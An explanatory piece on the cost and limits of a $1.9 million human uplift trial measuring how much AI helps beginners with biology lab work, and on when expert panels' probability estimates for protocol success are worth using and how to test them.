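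The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. One of its organizers, writing for METR, argues that finding people who can run a trial well is a bigger obstacle than money. He estimates that two well-known written tests of biology skills cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create, and models soon beat most such tests. Once a trial's organizers have recruited participants, testing an extra model costs little more. He proposes a large trial about every six months to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model.

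He also describes the limits of such trials. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A trial measures the model together with its users, who may not know how to get the best from it. For example, 40% of participants with AI access never uploaded an image. The trial covered only beginners doing established tasks, and a trial of expert teams working on new designs would be much harder to run.

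The researchers spent most of the $1.9 million measuring how much AI helps beginners, which required 153 beginners for eight weeks. To test whether one harmless protocol works, a laboratory needs a competent technician, the materials and perhaps a few days. If those are available, it should usually just run the protocol, since assembling a panel of experts might take longer than the experiment.

Elicitation is most useful when there are too many protocols to run them all, when each takes months or uses scarce material, or when someone has to decide before the results arrive. If a laboratory has 200 protocols, of which 30% would work, and can run only 20, choosing at random gives about six successes. If reviewers are twice as likely to shortlist a protocol that works as one that doesn't, 46% of the shortlisted protocols will work, and running 20 of those gives about nine successes. Reviewers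 can provide this improvement even if their probability estimates are poorly calibrated.

Calibration matters when a protocol is too dangerous to run and the probability itself affects a decision, such as whether to restrict access to a model. Expert judgment is most needed in these cases and hardest to check. The seed questions used to test the experts have to come from harmless work, and nobody has shown that people who judge routine protocols well also judge dangerous ones well. Decision-makers should treat the panel's probability as rough, even if the panel did well on its seed questions.

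Laboratories that use reviewers to choose protocols can test the reviewers' judgment with little extra work. Out of every 20 experiments, a laboratory could pick 16 from the reviewers' shortlist and four at random from the protocols they rejected. If the rejected protocols work as often as the shortlisted ones over several rounds, the reviewers' selection isn't improving the success rate. The laboratory can also use all 20 results as seed questions for reviewers who haven't seen the results.
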